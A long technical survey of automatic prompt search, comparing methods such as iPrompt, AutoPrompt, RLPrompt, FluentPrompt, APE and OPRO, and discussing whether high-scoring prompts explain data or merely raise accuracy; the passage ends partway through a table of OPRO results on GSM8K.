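# Searching for prompts that explain data and searching for prompts that raise accuracy

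## What does it mean for a prompt to explain data?

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). It generates text by picking a token, appending it and predicting again. A prompt is text that a person or another program supplies with an input to steer the output. *Large Language Models*, a draft textbook chapter by Jurafsky and Martin (2026), describes using a prompt to classify sentiment without retraining the model. One gives the model the words "The sentiment of the sentence 'I like Jackie Chan' is:" and compares the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next token.

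A model's performance can depend heavily on a prompt's punctuation or phrasing (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Automatic Prompt Engineering*), so many researchers now let a program search for the prompt. Most of them want a more accurate model, but a smaller line of work uses the same search to explain data. If placing a sentence before every example in a dataset makes a model give the right outputs, then perhaps that sentence describes how the outputs depend on the inputs. The clearest case is *iPrompt* (Singh, Morris and colleagues, 2022), later published as *Explaining Data Patterns in Natural Language with Language Models* (2023). Given pairs such as "2 5 → 7" and "3 1 → 4", its method should return "Add the inputs", or something that means the same.

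### Prompts, executors and proposers

A discrete prompt consists of tokens, so a person can at least read it. A soft prompt is a list of numbers in the same format as the vectors the model uses to represent tokens, and a program tunes these numbers directly. Li and colleagues treat the search for either kind as the same optimisation problem over different spaces.

Soft prompts are poor candidates for explaining data. One could try to read a soft prompt by replacing each vector with the nearest token, but *Prompt Waywardness* (2021) hypothesizes that for any text, there is a soft prompt that translates into that text and still solves the task nearly as well as the best one. If so, a soft prompt that makes a model add numbers might translate into a cooking instruction.

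Every search over discrete prompts has a proposer and an executor. The proposer produces candidate prompts. It may be a second language model, the same model in another role, or a simple procedure that swaps one token for another. The executor is the model that receives a candidate prompt with each example, and the program scores its outputs. The score depends on both the prompt and the executor, so the same prompt may do well with one model and badly with another.

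### The search problem

Suppose a dataset contains n pairs of an input x and a correct output y. The search looks for

ŝ = argmax over s in S of [ log p(y₁ | s, x₁) + log p(y₂ | s, x₂) + … + log p(yₙ | s, xₙ) ]

Here s is a candidate string and S is the set of strings the search may consider. The term p(yᵢ | s, xᵢ) is the probability that the executor assigns to the correct output yᵢ, given the prompt s and the input xᵢ. The logarithm of a probability is 0 when the probability is 1 and falls without limit as the probability approaches 0, so a prompt that makes even a few correct outputs very improbable gets a much lower sum. "Argmax" selects the string with the largest sum, which is called ŝ. The executor stays fixed while s varies. If an output has several tokens, its probability is the product of each token's probability given everything before it, and the logarithm turns this product into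 a sum.

The formula has variants. Singh, Morris and colleagues write each term as the log-probability of a whole string, in which a template combines the prompt, input and output. The version above scores only the output, which is the part their argument concerns. Li and colleagues allow any measure of performance in place of the log-probability. Accuracy, the usual choice, is coarser because it counts a correct answer the same whether the executor gave it a probability of 0.51 or 0.99.

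A small example shows the formula at work. The probabilities in the table are invented, and the logarithms are natural ones.

| Candidate prompt | 2 5 → 7 | 3 1 → 4 | 2 2 → 4 | Sum of logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the inputs | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 | −0.43 |
| Multiply the inputs | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.90 | −7.01 |
| lantern && ofof Tuesday | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 | −1.71 |

The sum for "Add the inputs" is −0.223 − 0.105 − 0.105, or about −0.43. This is the highest of the three, so the search returns the right sentence. The pair "2 2 → 4" doesn't help choose between adding and multiplying, because both give 4. A dataset of only such pairs would leave the two sentences tied, however many pairs it held.

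The meaningless string in the bottom row scores higher than "Multiply the inputs", which is readable but false. If the executor's probability after the meaningless string were 0.95 on all three pairs, the string's sum would rise to −0.15, the highest of all. The sum doesn't depend on what a string means. Meaning can enter only through S, which Singh, Morris and colleagues restrict to fluent strings, those that read like ordinary language. That restriction would remove the meaningless string but keep "Multiply the inputs". It would also keep a sentence like "Answer with a single digit", which might raise the probability of every correct answer here without mentioning addition.

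### Three aims that share the formula

Most people who run such a search want a better score on a task, such as classifying reviews or solving word problems. They judge a prompt by how well it performs on examples that the search did not use. Whoever uses the executor never has to understand the prompt, or even read it. Other practical limits, such as length, may matter more, and Li and colleagues discuss searches that cap it. If the prompt stops working when a new model replaces the old one, the user can run the search again.

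A search for an explanation of the data succeeds when the string it finds is true of the relation between x and y and a person can understand it. In *Rethinking Interpretability in the Era of Large Language Models*, Singh, Inala and colleagues (2024) define interpretation as the extraction of relevant knowledge about relationships "either contained in data or learned by the model". They treat explaining a dataset and explaining a model as separate problems, and they place iPrompt under the former. The user is a scientist or an analyst who uses the executor as a measuring instrument and may have no further interest in it after getting the string.

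When a prompt is meant to explain data, its score helps to check the explanation. Language models readily produce fluent but baseless explanations. Singh, Inala and colleagues consider this the field's main difficulty, and they present iPrompt's check on predictions as a way to avoid such explanations. But accuracy on a held-out set falls far short of their ideal test, which is to study whether people who use an explanation in a real setting get better outcomes. They favor this test because people's ratings of an explanation may not carry over into practice.

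The same search can also show what the executor can do. In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) tested models for factual knowledge with fill-in-the-blank sentences. A model might fail to complete "Obama is a _ by profession" but succeed with "Obama worked as a _", so a failure may be due to the prompt. Any one prompt therefore gives only a lower bound on the knowledge in the model. By searching for better prompts, Jiang and colleagues raised accuracy on LAMA, a benchmark of such facts, from 31.1% to 39.6%. This kind of search is for researchers who study the model, and it succeeds when it tightens the bound, as it did here.

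*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) has this aim too, although later work often treats it as a tool for raising accuracy. Shin and colleagues state that their goal is to analyse models, and they concede that their prompts lack interpretability. That is acceptable for their purpose, but a prompt that supplies the answers is not, so in their tests of factual knowledge they barred the search from using proper nouns or any token that appeared as a correct answer in the training data. Only a prompt's success is evidence about what the model knows. When their prompts did little better than chance on two datasets of paraphrase and entailment, Shin and colleagues declined to conclude that the model lacked the relevant knowledge.

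The same result can meet one of these aims and fail another. Suppose the lantern string, which scored 0.95, works equally well on new pairs. A user who wanted sums done has succeeded, and a researcher has learned that the executor can add small numbers, but the analyst who wanted to know what the data contain has learned nothing. Now suppose the executor is too weak to add, so "Add the inputs" scores no better than gibberish. The sentence is still true of the data, because the executor affects only its score.

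### Describing a regularity and giving its cause

"Explanation" can mean a description of the pattern relating outputs to inputs, or an account of what causes that pattern and what would happen if somebody intervened. In the addition data the two coincide, because whoever made the dataset produced the outputs by adding.

Descriptive and causal explanations often differ in observational data. Shmueli, a statistician, discusses the hypothesis that health insurance increases demand for health services, where the available data record who has insurance and how often each person consults a doctor. "Insured people see doctors more often" could describe such data accurately. Insurance might be the reason, or people in poor health might be more likely both to get insurance and to need a doctor. A prompt search over these records could find the sentence but could not determine which explanation is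 right, because the score depends on the recorded pairs and the executor's response to them, and both are the same under either explanation. "Explaining data" in the prompt literature therefore mostly means describing the data, and a causal reading needs an experiment or a theory from elsewhere.

Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, distinguishes three uses of a statistical model. Explanatory modelling tests causal hypotheses, predictive modelling aims at accurate values for new observations, and descriptive modelling summarises the structure of the data compactly, with little or no reliance on causal theory. In these terms, a search for a prompt that raises accuracy is predictive, and a search for a prompt that says something about the data is mainly descriptive, even if it is called explanatory. Shmueli (2019), in the slides *To Explain To Predict or To Describe?*, lists the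 belief that one model is best for all three purposes as a misconception.

The formal argument starts from a theory on which some construct 𝒳 causes another construct 𝒴 through a function ℱ. The researcher has only measurements, X and Y, and fits a function f to them. For explanation, f should match ℱ as closely as possible. For prediction, f is a tool for producing good values of Y, and a function that differs from ℱ may be the better tool. The reason lies in how the expected squared error of a prediction breaks down:

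expected error = variance of Y + bias² + variance of the estimate

The variance of Y is noise that remains even with a perfect model. Bias comes from using the wrong form of f, and the variance of the estimate comes from fitting f to only a sample. Someone who wants to explain data tries above all to keep bias small, while someone who wants to predict minimises the sum of all three terms and may accept some bias if doing so reduces the variance of the estimate by more.

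An appendix to *To Explain or to Predict?* works out when a wrong model predicts better than the true one, for a case where the true model is y = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + ε and ε is noise with variance σ². Leaving out x₂ makes the model wrong but leaves one fewer coefficient to estimate. If x₂ is uncorrelated with x₁ in the sample, the wrong model predicts better when σ² > β₂² × (the sum of the squared values of x₂). If, to use invented numbers, β₂ is 0.5, σ² is 4, and x₂ is always +1 or −1, the sum of squares equals the number of observations, n, and the condition becomes 4 > 0.25n. The model that omits a real cause therefore gives better predictions on average with fewer than 16 observations, and the true model does with more than 16.

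This argument applies only partly to prompts. In it, the gap between the true model and the best predictor comes from noise and small samples, and Shmueli quotes two other statisticians who say the gap may close when data are unlimited or free of noise. Addition data are already free of noise, yet a meaningless string that reliably makes the executor add would still score high over a million pairs. In prompt search, the executor's response to a string need not follow from what the string means to a person, and more data alone does not remove this further source of error.

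Shmueli also gives the example of a contest that Netflix announced in 2006 for better predictions of its users' film ratings. The methods that did best were ones nobody could interpret. A leading team found that attributes of the films, such as actors and director, could explain some of the users' behaviour but did not make its well-tuned models more accurate. A study of why people like certain films would almost certainly have needed those attributes.

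Accuracy is still relevant to explanation. Shmueli treats explanatory power and predictive power as two dimensions, says every model has some of each, and argues that predictive success can suggest new hypotheses and expose theories that no longer fit the facts. But a wrong account can predict well. Ptolemaic astronomy, which put the Earth at the centre, remained useful to navigators long after astronomers had shown it to be false.

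Treating a high-scoring prompt as an explanation of the data relies on what Singh, Morris and colleagues call a core assumption, that semantically accurate prompts lead a model to give the correct output a higher probability. Even if this holds, a high score does not show that a prompt is accurate unless false or uninformative prompts score lower. Text can help a model for reasons unrelated to its truth. Jurafsky and Martin note that solved examples in a prompt can improve results even when their answers are wrong. When the best-scoring prompt also states the pattern is therefore an empirical question for any method of this kind.

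## What do AutoPrompt and RLPrompt optimise, and why are their prompts unreadable?

AutoPrompt (2020) and RLPrompt (2022) search for a short string of tokens that raises a score on labelled examples. In their standard form, neither method rewards readability, so the set S of permitted strings contains nearly every string of a fixed length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²³ strings of five tokens. That is too many for any program to try, and the two methods differ mainly in how they avoid having to try them all.

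### AutoPrompt

AutoPrompt was built to probe what masked language models know. These models fill in a missing token using the text on both sides of it. Shin and colleagues ran the prompts on BERT (110 million parameters) and RoBERTa (355 million parameters).

AutoPrompt starts from a template, which for film reviews consists of the review, a few "trigger tokens" and a blank. The trigger tokens are the prompt, and they stay the same for every review. To get the model's probability for "positive", AutoPrompt adds up the probabilities of a small set of label words in the blank, and it does the same for "negative". To choose the label words, it trains a simple classifier on the model's internal representation of the blank, then takes the vocabulary words that the classifier scores highest for each class. For positive reviews these included "marvelous" and "philanthrop".

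Every trigger token starts out as a blank, and the program improves the tokens one at a time. Inside the model each token has an embedding, a vector of numbers. For a given position, the program computes the gradient g, which states how fast the log-probability of the correct labels would change with a small change in each number of that position's embedding. The estimated gain from replacing the current token with another token w is

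gain(w) ≈ (e_w − e_current) · g

where e_w and e_current are the two embeddings, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. To take invented numbers in two dimensions, let g be (0.5, −1) and the current embedding (1, 0). A token at (0, −3) then has an estimated gain of 2.5, and a token at (1, 1) has an estimated loss of 1. Since e_current · g is the same for every candidate, Shin and colleagues rank tokens by e_w · g alone. Ranking the entire vocabulary costs about as much as running the model forwards and backwards once.

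This estimate is linear, so it may be inaccurate for tokens whose embeddings are far from the current one's. AutoPrompt therefore uses it only to shortlist the top k tokens, with k set to 10 or 100 in the sentiment experiments. It then runs the model with each shortlisted token in place, on a separate batch of examples, and keeps the one that gives the correct labels the highest probability. At the end it returns the prompt that did best on held-out data during the search. The procedure chooses each token for how much it improves the output given the tokens already around it, however odd, and never checks whether neighbouring tokens fit together as language.

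On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, RoBERTa reached 91.4% accuracy with AutoPrompt's trigger tokens, "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally", and 85.2% with a manual prompt, "this movie was" followed by the blank. The trigger tokens may not account for the whole difference, because AutoPrompt could also use several label words per class, while the manual prompt had only one. Going from one label word to three raised RoBERTa's accuracy by about ten points, but changing the number of trigger tokens had little effect.

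The strings are ungrammatical, but many of their words are relevant. Reviewers write about "atmosphere" and "dialogue", and "totally" often comes before a judgement. When Shin and colleagues tested BERT on facts about which position an athlete plays, the search returned "ediatric striker ice baseman defensive". A reader could guess that the data concern sport, and might even guess the relation.

Across all the factual relations tested, AutoPrompt's best setting gave the right answer 43.3% of the time, compared with 31.1% for manual prompts. But it did worse on some relations. For the one between a capital and its country, the plain words "is the capital of" gave the right answer 73.9% of the time, compared with 40.2% for AutoPrompt's string. So a readable string can beat the one the search returns, and Shin and colleagues describe their greedy search as sometimes brittle. They also found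 that when one label dominated the training data, the prompts often just made that label more likely, which means such prompts reflect, at best, how common the labels are.

### RLPrompt

AutoPrompt needs the executor's gradients, which users cannot get from models available only through an online interface. *RLPrompt* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2022) instead uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its behaviour according to a reward. Its proposer is a "policy network" made of a small language model, distilGPT-2, and an inserted layer. Training changes the layer's 3.1 million parameters and leaves distilGPT-2's 82 million fixed. The policy network picks the prompt one token at a time. The executor then runs the complete prompt on the examples, and the program uses the reward for the outputs to adjust the inserted layer. After training, the program reads off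 the most probable token at each step and discards the layer, because the user needs only the string.

For classification, the reward is based on the gap between the probability of the correct label and that of the most probable wrong label. The gap is positive when the executor answers correctly. The program multiplies positive gaps by 200 and negative gaps by 180, then averages the results over the training examples. Deng and colleagues call this a piecewise reward. They worried that rewarding the probability of the correct label directly might lead the policy to degenerate prompts that make one class very probable whatever the input.

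Suppose a dataset has one positive and one negative review, and a prompt always gives "positive" a probability of 0.9. Its gaps are 0.8 and −0.8, which give rewards of 160 and −144 and an average reward of 8. A prompt that gives the correct label a probability of 0.6 on both reviews has gaps of 0.2 and an average reward of 40. In tests on two datasets, the piecewise reward led to strong prompts more consistently than a non-piecewise version.

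A second correction deals with inputs of unequal difficulty. Deng and colleagues also used RLPrompt to rewrite negative reviews as positive ones and the reverse, and some sentences need only a word or two changed, so nearly any prompt earns a high reward on them. For each input, the program therefore compares several prompts and turns each reward into a z-score:

z = (reward of this prompt − mean reward of the prompts tried on this input) / their standard deviation

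A prompt is now rewarded for doing better than other prompts on the same sentence. Without this step, training easily collapsed under the original settings. Both corrections concern the outputs, so they can penalise a prompt that makes the executor ignore the input, but they don't take the prompt's wording into account.

With RoBERTa-large running the prompts and 16 training examples per class, RLPrompt's five-token prompts averaged 75.8% accuracy over seven datasets. Manual prompts averaged 68.6% and AutoPrompt 56.7%. On SST-2, AutoPrompt scored 75.0%, compared with the 91.4% that Shin and colleagues had obtained with the full training set. Deng and colleagues attributed AutoPrompt's poor performance to approximations that are unstable when data are scarce.

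The RLPrompt paper also tested written instructions that described each task and its labels. On AG's News, where the model sorts articles into world, sports, business and technology, these instructions gave 54.8% accuracy. A manual template that added only the word "News:" gave 76.9%, and RLPrompt's five tokens gave 80.2%. A correct description of the task worked poorly as a prompt for this 2019 model, which had not been trained to follow instructions.

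Some of the optimised strings are gibberish. "imentariesariesaryary" reached 80% on AG's News, and one prompt for rewriting reviews was "Parameters Comparison )=( Compare either". Others contain recognisable words that recur across runs, such as "Absolutely" and "downright" for sentiment. When Deng and colleagues placed "Absolutely" alone between the review and the blank, RoBERTa-large reached 91.7% on SST-2, because "great" or "terrible" naturally follows "absolutely". This prompt is readable, but it doesn't describe what makes a review positive.

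The strings also work with models other than the one used in the search. Two-token prompts from RoBERTa-base scored 88.2% on SST-2 with that model and 89.9% with RoBERTa-large. Prompts from the medium-sized GPT-2, which unlike RoBERTa predicts text from left to right, scored 82.1% with GPT-2 medium and 90.5% with RoBERTa-large. Prompts transferred less well from large models to small ones. Those from RoBERTa-large fell from 90.7% to 76.8% with the smallest model in the RoBERTa family. Deng and colleagues infer that different models have learned shared structures that such prompts activate. The transfer shows that a quirk of one model can't fully explain why the prompts work, but the shared structures could come from the models' similar training text and be unrelated to the rule behind a particular dataset.

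### Does forcing fluency yield an explanation?

If the prompts are unreadable because S contains gibberish, one could remove it. Deng and colleagues tried this on the rewriting task by letting the policy choose each token only from the 20 to which GPT-2 assigned the highest probability, given the preceding tokens. They measured fluency by perplexity. A perplexity of 82 means that a language model's average uncertainty about each token was the same as for a choice among 82 equally likely tokens.

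The restriction cut the prompts' average perplexity from about 254,000 to 82, but it also lowered performance. Each rewritten sentence was scored for keeping the content, having the intended sentiment and being grammatical. The main measure multiplies these three scores for each sentence and averages the products. Three unrestricted prompts scored between 58.9 and 62.8, three restricted ones scored between 46.0 and 47.4, and using no prompt scored 33.6.

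The fluent prompts did not describe the task either. For turning negative reviews into positive ones, the search found "I love my life (". This prompt is cheerful, and GPT-2 may continue in the same mood, but a reader couldn't tell from it that the task is to rewrite a sentence and keep its meaning.

Readable prompts need not score so much lower. One manual prompt, which presented the input as some text followed by a rewrite that is "more positive", scored 62.3, level with the best gibberish. It was longer than five tokens and had words on both sides of the input. Another manual prompt, an explicit instruction to change the sentiment and keep the meaning, scored 50.5. The experiment therefore measured only how much fluency lowers the score among five-token prompts that this search can find.

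Shi, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Human Readable Prompt Tuning*, built fluency into the quantity they optimised. Their method, FluentPrompt, looks for prompts with a low "energy":

E(prompt) = −λ_task · log p(correct label | prompt, input) − λ_fluency · log p(prompt)

The first term is the usual score with its sign reversed. The second is large when a language model assigns the prompt a low probability. The two weights, λ_task and λ_fluency, add to 1. At each step the program moves the prompt's embeddings in the direction that lowers the energy, adds random noise that shrinks over time, and replaces each embedding with that of the nearest real token. The noise produces varied prompts, which Shi and colleagues wanted because they were studying what good prompts have in common.

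With GPT-2 large as executor, accuracy on SST-2 rose from 66.5% without a prompt to 87.5% with the prompt 'Kubrick, "The Shining'. A version of the search without the fluency term or the noise found a garbled string that reached 87.6%, but its perplexity was above a million, compared with 13.1 for the Kubrick prompt. On Amazon product reviews, "mascara" followed by two line breaks raised accuracy from 75.8% to 82.2%. The Kubrick and mascara prompts are readable, but neither states a rule for telling good reviews from bad ones.

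In these experiments the fluency term improved accuracy, contrary to what Deng and colleagues had found. Average accuracy with ten-token prompts rose from 87.6% to 88.9% on SST-2, from 75.3% to 86.4% on the Amazon reviews and from 74.6% to 76.4% on AG's News. The tasks and executors differed, but the constraint was also much weaker, since the best fluency weight was only 0.003, whereas the earlier constraint banned all but 20 tokens. With this weight, the average log-perplexity on SST-2 was still 9.86, a perplexity of about 19,000 if the logarithm is natural, so most of the prompts must have been much less readable than the one about Kubrick. The trade-off between fluency and score therefore depends on how strongly the search favours fluency, and a mild preference may simply steer it away from bad strings.

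Shi and colleagues found two properties that correlated with high accuracy. The first is calibration. A model may favour the word "positive" before it has read any review, and a good prompt can offset this bias. They measured this by giving the model a neutral sentence, "This is a movie review", after each prompt and checking how evenly it split its probability among the label words. Prompts that gave a more even split tended to be more accurate, with rank correlations of 0.61, 0.75 and 0.43 on the three datasets. This would explain why words like "disappointing" appear in prompts that help classify both positive and negative reviews.

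The second property is topic. Shi and colleagues had GPT-3 continue the ten best prompts and ten random sentences, then counted words typical of each dataset's subject. For SST-2, the average was 23.4 such words for the best prompts and 1.3 for the random sentences.

They then searched for prompts using only these two properties and unlabelled text. The resulting prompts averaged 88.2% on SST-2, almost the same as the 88.9% from the search with labels. This is strong evidence against reading such prompts as explanations, because prompts found without labels cannot have worked by capturing the relation between reviews and labels from the data. Labels mattered more on AG's News, where accuracy was 49.7% without a prompt, 68.0% with the unsupervised search and 76.4% with the supervised one.

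Shi and colleagues report finding no prompts that directly stated the task. They suggest this may be because GPT-2 was not trained to follow instructions, and propose repeating the search with a model that was.

### Why unreadable strings work

*Prompt Waywardness* had already discussed searching for prompts that are both useful and readable by maximising the product of how well a soft prompt solves a task and how readable its nearest tokens are. It argues that some solutions will do well on both counts even though their text is irrelevant to the task or contradicts it.

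The experiments covered five classification datasets and 62 irrelevant texts. On average, the soft prompts matched the chosen text almost word for word and lost less than 2% of the accuracy of unrestricted ones. One soft prompt that read as an instruction to combine two facts and write down the conclusion sorted AG's News articles with 89.2% accuracy. Soft prompts that translated into a correct description of the task lost about as much accuracy as those that translated into irrelevant text.

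The proposed reason is partly geometric. Infinitely many vectors have the same nearest token, so translating a soft prompt into its nearest tokens discards nearly all its information. The prompt also enters before the first layer, so small differences between those vectors can grow into large differences in output as they pass through a deep network. The constraint lowered accuracy by 1.2% with the smallest GPT-2 and by 0.2% with the largest.

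This explains soft prompts better than it explains AutoPrompt's strings. With a discrete prompt, the executor receives exactly the embeddings of the tokens that a person reads. So if "mascara" helps, we have to ask what the model does with that token.

Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023), in *Unnatural language processing*, looked for an explanation inside the executor. They compared human prompts, AutoPrompt strings and soft prompts on factual relations, using two OPT models. With the larger, 1.3-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 28.8% for human prompts, 46.1% for AutoPrompt strings and 58.0% for soft prompts. The AutoPrompt strings had a perplexity of about 30,000, compared with 400 for the human prompts. The string "Antarctica = sequelsStationrough" was better than human wording at naming the continent of a place, but it contains one of the possible answers. Shin and colleagues had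 applied a rule intended to prevent this in their own factual tests.

Kervadec and colleagues then recorded which units became active in the network's feed-forward layers, which are thought to store facts. On a scale from 0 to 100, the active units overlapped by 33 to 66 for two prompts of the same type, but by only 13 to 26 for two prompts of different types. A simple classifier could identify a prompt's type from the activity in any layer. They also looked up which words most activated the units typical of each type. Units typical of human prompts responded to ordinary words, while those typical of AutoPrompt strings responded more to programming terms, symbols and word fragments.

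The low overlap is the firmer of these findings, because only four units in each model met the criteria for being typical of AutoPrompt strings, a small sample for drawing conclusions about what such units do. Kervadec and colleagues say they have not explained why machine-generated prompts do better. They did show that the effect depends on what the model has learned. When they ran AutoPrompt on untrained OPT models with random parameters, accuracy was 0% in nearly all cases.

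Other studies examined which parts of the strings matter. *Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?* (2023) found that AutoPrompt strings with higher accuracy were more relevant in meaning to the relation they were optimised for, and that the information was concentrated towards the end of the string. *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024) reports similar results for a model with 6.9 billion parameters. The last token was extremely hard to remove, and replacing it almost always ruined the result, but many earlier tokens could be removed. Replacements that worked were often loosely related in meaning to the original token, such as "then" for "before". Part of an unreadable string may therefore be filler, present only because the search has to produce a fixed number of tokens. The last token matters more because it comes directly before the answer, where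 it can narrow down what kind of word should follow.

Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, make the strongest case that unreadable strings carry meaning. They took an ordinary text, such as a statement that a company's share price had risen by 20%, and searched for a garbled string from which language models could reconstruct it. They then gave other models the string with a question in plain English.

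Five models that had played no part in the search answered questions about invented entities, which no model could answer from memory. They averaged 80% accuracy with the text found by the search, 98% with the original text, and 54% with a version that shuffled the words and added special characters. On simple arithmetic problems, they averaged 54% with the text found by the search, 88% with the original and 27% with the shuffled version. Duan and colleagues removed one token at a time and found that the tokens that mattered most came mainly from the original text. Their analysis of the inner layers suggests that models pick out these keywords and use the question to help work out a sensible order for them.

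The search for these strings began with a meaning and rewarded strings that preserved it, whereas AutoPrompt rewards correct labels and has no original sentence to preserve. Duan and colleagues also started each search from the shuffled words of the original, and results were significantly worse when they excluded those words. So a model can recover a message from a string that looks like noise if someone has encoded one in it. A string optimised only for labels may not contain a message, and the FluentPrompt results suggest that it often doesn't need one.

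### Token-level search in 2026

Most of the results above come from models without instruction training. Zhou and Ou (2026), in *BayesPO*, published in July 2026, ran a token-level search on models from the Qwen2.5 family that do have it. They treat the prompt as an unknown quantity to infer from the data:

P(prompt | data) ∝ P(prompt) × P(y₁ | prompt, x₁) × … × P(yₙ | prompt, xₙ)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor on the right is the prompt's probability as text under a language model, and the others are the executor's probabilities for the correct outputs. Taking the negative logarithm gives an energy with the same two components as FluentPrompt's, equally weighted. The program uses gradients to propose a new token for one position at a time, then accepts or rejects it by a rule designed to sample prompts in proportion to their probability. Several searches run in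 parallel, some more likely to accept worse prompts, and they exchange results so that the main search is less likely to get stuck.

In a small demonstration, the search came close to describing a task from a random start. Given four pairs of English sentences and their translations into classical Chinese, it found a Chinese prompt that means "Write it as a simple ancient Chinese expression." For the task of giving a word's opposite, it found an instruction to generate a negative statement, which is related but wrong. Both prompts are the best results of ten runs, and Zhou and Ou fixed the opening words to encourage instruction-like prompts. Still, neither resembles "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally", which somewhat supports the idea that instruction training makes descriptive prompts easier to find.

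The main experiment used 24 tasks with six examples each and a model with 7 billion parameters. Zhou and Ou started from prompts that a language model had written and used the search to revise them. Average accuracy rose from 60.04% to 63.23%. All the prompts began with "The instruction was to", and the table shows the words that followed in four of them. The full prompts continue beyond the words shown, often with a stray question or remark.

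| Actual task | Before the search | Accuracy (%) | After the search | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the larger of two animals | take two animals and return the one that is more intelligent | 51 | take two numbers and find the one that is more significant | 66 |
| Add two numbers | take two numbers as inputs and produce their sum as output | 95 | take two halves of input and make their sum into output | 99 |
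| Translate English into French | translate words from French to English | 49 | translate words from English to French | 40 |
| Give a word's second letter | extract the second letter of the word | 10 | generate the second letter of a word | 63 |

The animal prompt described its task wrongly before the search and arguably even more wrongly afterwards, since the inputs are not numbers, but accuracy rose by 15 points. The search turned the addition prompt from a correct description into a muddled one, and accuracy rose by only four points. The French prompt initially had the direction of translation backwards. The search corrected it, and accuracy fell by nine points.

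The second-letter prompt fits the more favourable reading, that search repairs bad descriptions. The original prompt switched partway through to asking for the penultimate letter, and Zhou and Ou credit the gain to the revised prompt's return to the second letter. But the revised prompt still mentions the penultimate letter later. Zhou and Ou find the largest gains where the first prompt had misdescribed the task, though the repaired prompt did not always describe it accurately.

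Lower energy did not guarantee better accuracy either. When the task was to pick out the animals from a list of words, the search lowered the energy from 324 to 147, but accuracy fell from 81% to 49%. The revised prompt included a new condition that the words be four or five characters long, which probably fit the six examples but not others. Zhou and Ou regard this as overfitting and propose methods that could handle more examples, although their search is already about ten times slower than having a language model write the prompts. More examples should expose a false condition like this one, but they would help less with the prompt that calls animals numbers, because its higher accuracy was on test examples that the search had never used.

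## What is optimised when a language model writes the prompts?

The prompts that Zhou and Ou revised came from a language model, and each began with "The instruction was to". Honovich, Shaham and colleagues (2022), in *Instruction Induction*, had used nearly the same words to test whether a model can describe the pattern in a set of examples. They gave the model five pairs of inputs and outputs, with a story about a friend who had received an instruction and written an output for each input. The text ended with "The instruction was", and the model completed the sentence. For pairs such as "Sorry I messed up" and "I apologise for my wrongdoings", one completion was "translate the inputs into more formal language".

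In this procedure, the proposer writes one instruction and the experimenters judge it afterwards, so there is no search. Honovich and colleagues hoped the procedure might become a way of learning from data that produces a description people can read, which is close to the aim of explaining data. Later methods kept the proposer but used it mainly to raise accuracy.

### Two ways to judge an instruction

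Honovich and colleagues tested models on 24 tasks, including forming plurals, giving antonyms and rating how similar two sentences are. For each task, they collected ten instructions written by people and discarded any that were wrong. They scored each generated instruction in two ways. BERTScore uses a language model's representations of words to measure how closely the instruction's wording resembles that of the nearest human instruction. Execution accuracy measures how often an executor gives the right output on 100 new inputs, given the instruction but no examples.

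Instructions from the largest InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, scored 44.4 on BERTScore and 43.6 on execution accuracy. Those from a separate group of people scored 60.0 and 66.4, and those from the original GPT-3 scored 14.6 and 6.5.

BERTScore depends on an instruction's wording, while the other measure depends on what the executor does with it, so the two can disagree. GPT-3 often wrote "Write an output for every input", which fits any task. This shares some wording with the human instructions simply because it is phrased as one, and that inflates its BERTScore even though it gives an executor little information about the task.

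Execution accuracy can be misleading too. For plurals, InstructGPT's most common instruction was to add an "s" to each word. This is wrong for many nouns, but the executor often produced the correct plural anyway, such as "lives" for "life". For turning sentences into the passive, 98% of InstructGPT's instructions were to swap the subject and object, which, taken literally, turns "The authors supported the scientist" into "The scientist supported the authors". GPT-3's instructions for the same task were unrelated to it, yet they scored higher. About a quarter of them read "The friend wrote the following output:", which, for unknown reasons, often led the executor to write passive sentences.

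A defensible description of a task can also fail as a prompt. For antonyms, 60% of InstructGPT's instructions were "Reverse the input". A person might take this to mean reversing the meaning, but the model that executed it reversed the letters.

Unlike BERTScore, execution accuracy needs no reference description, so it can be used on data whose pattern nobody has yet described. Later methods therefore adopted it, and used it to choose prompts as well as to judge them.

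### APE and OPRO

*Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues, 2022) introduced Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE). A language model reads some examples and writes many candidate instructions. APE tries each candidate on a small part of the training data, drops those with low scores and tests the rest on more data. It returns the instruction with the highest average score, which is either execution accuracy or the log-probability of the correct outputs. With the log-probability, this is the same objective that defined ŝ, but S now contains only the instructions the language model writes.

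With InstructGPT as executor, APE's instructions did at least as well as human-written ones on all 24 tasks. The average over the middle half of the results was 0.810 for APE and 0.749 for people. APE also beat the single instructions of Honovich and colleagues on every task, which shows the benefit of writing many candidates and selecting among them. Zhou and colleagues also tried asking the model for variations on the best candidates, but the top instruction tended to stay the same, so they left this step out by default.

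"Human-level" in the title refers to accuracy, and a better description of a task does not always lead to higher accuracy. In the earlier experiments, the executor did worse on some tasks with descriptions that Honovich and colleagues had verified than with the control group's unverified ones, probably because its outputs varied randomly.

By default, APE doesn't show its proposer how the candidates scored. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2023) presents OPRO, a method that does. At each step, the proposer receives a "meta-prompt" containing the 20 best instructions so far with their training accuracies, three examples of the task, and a request for a new instruction with "a score as high as possible". The proposer writes eight instructions, and the program scores them before the next step. OPRO's stated objective is to maximise task accuracy.

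The table shows some results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with Google's PaLM 2-L as executor.

| Instruction | Source | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| (none) | baseline | 34.0 |
| Let's work this out in a step by step way … (shortened) | APE | 58.8 |
| Let's solve the problem. | baseline | 60.8 |
| Let's think step by step. | written by people | 71.8 |
| Break this down. | OPRO | 79.9 |
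| Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step. | OPRO | 80.2 |

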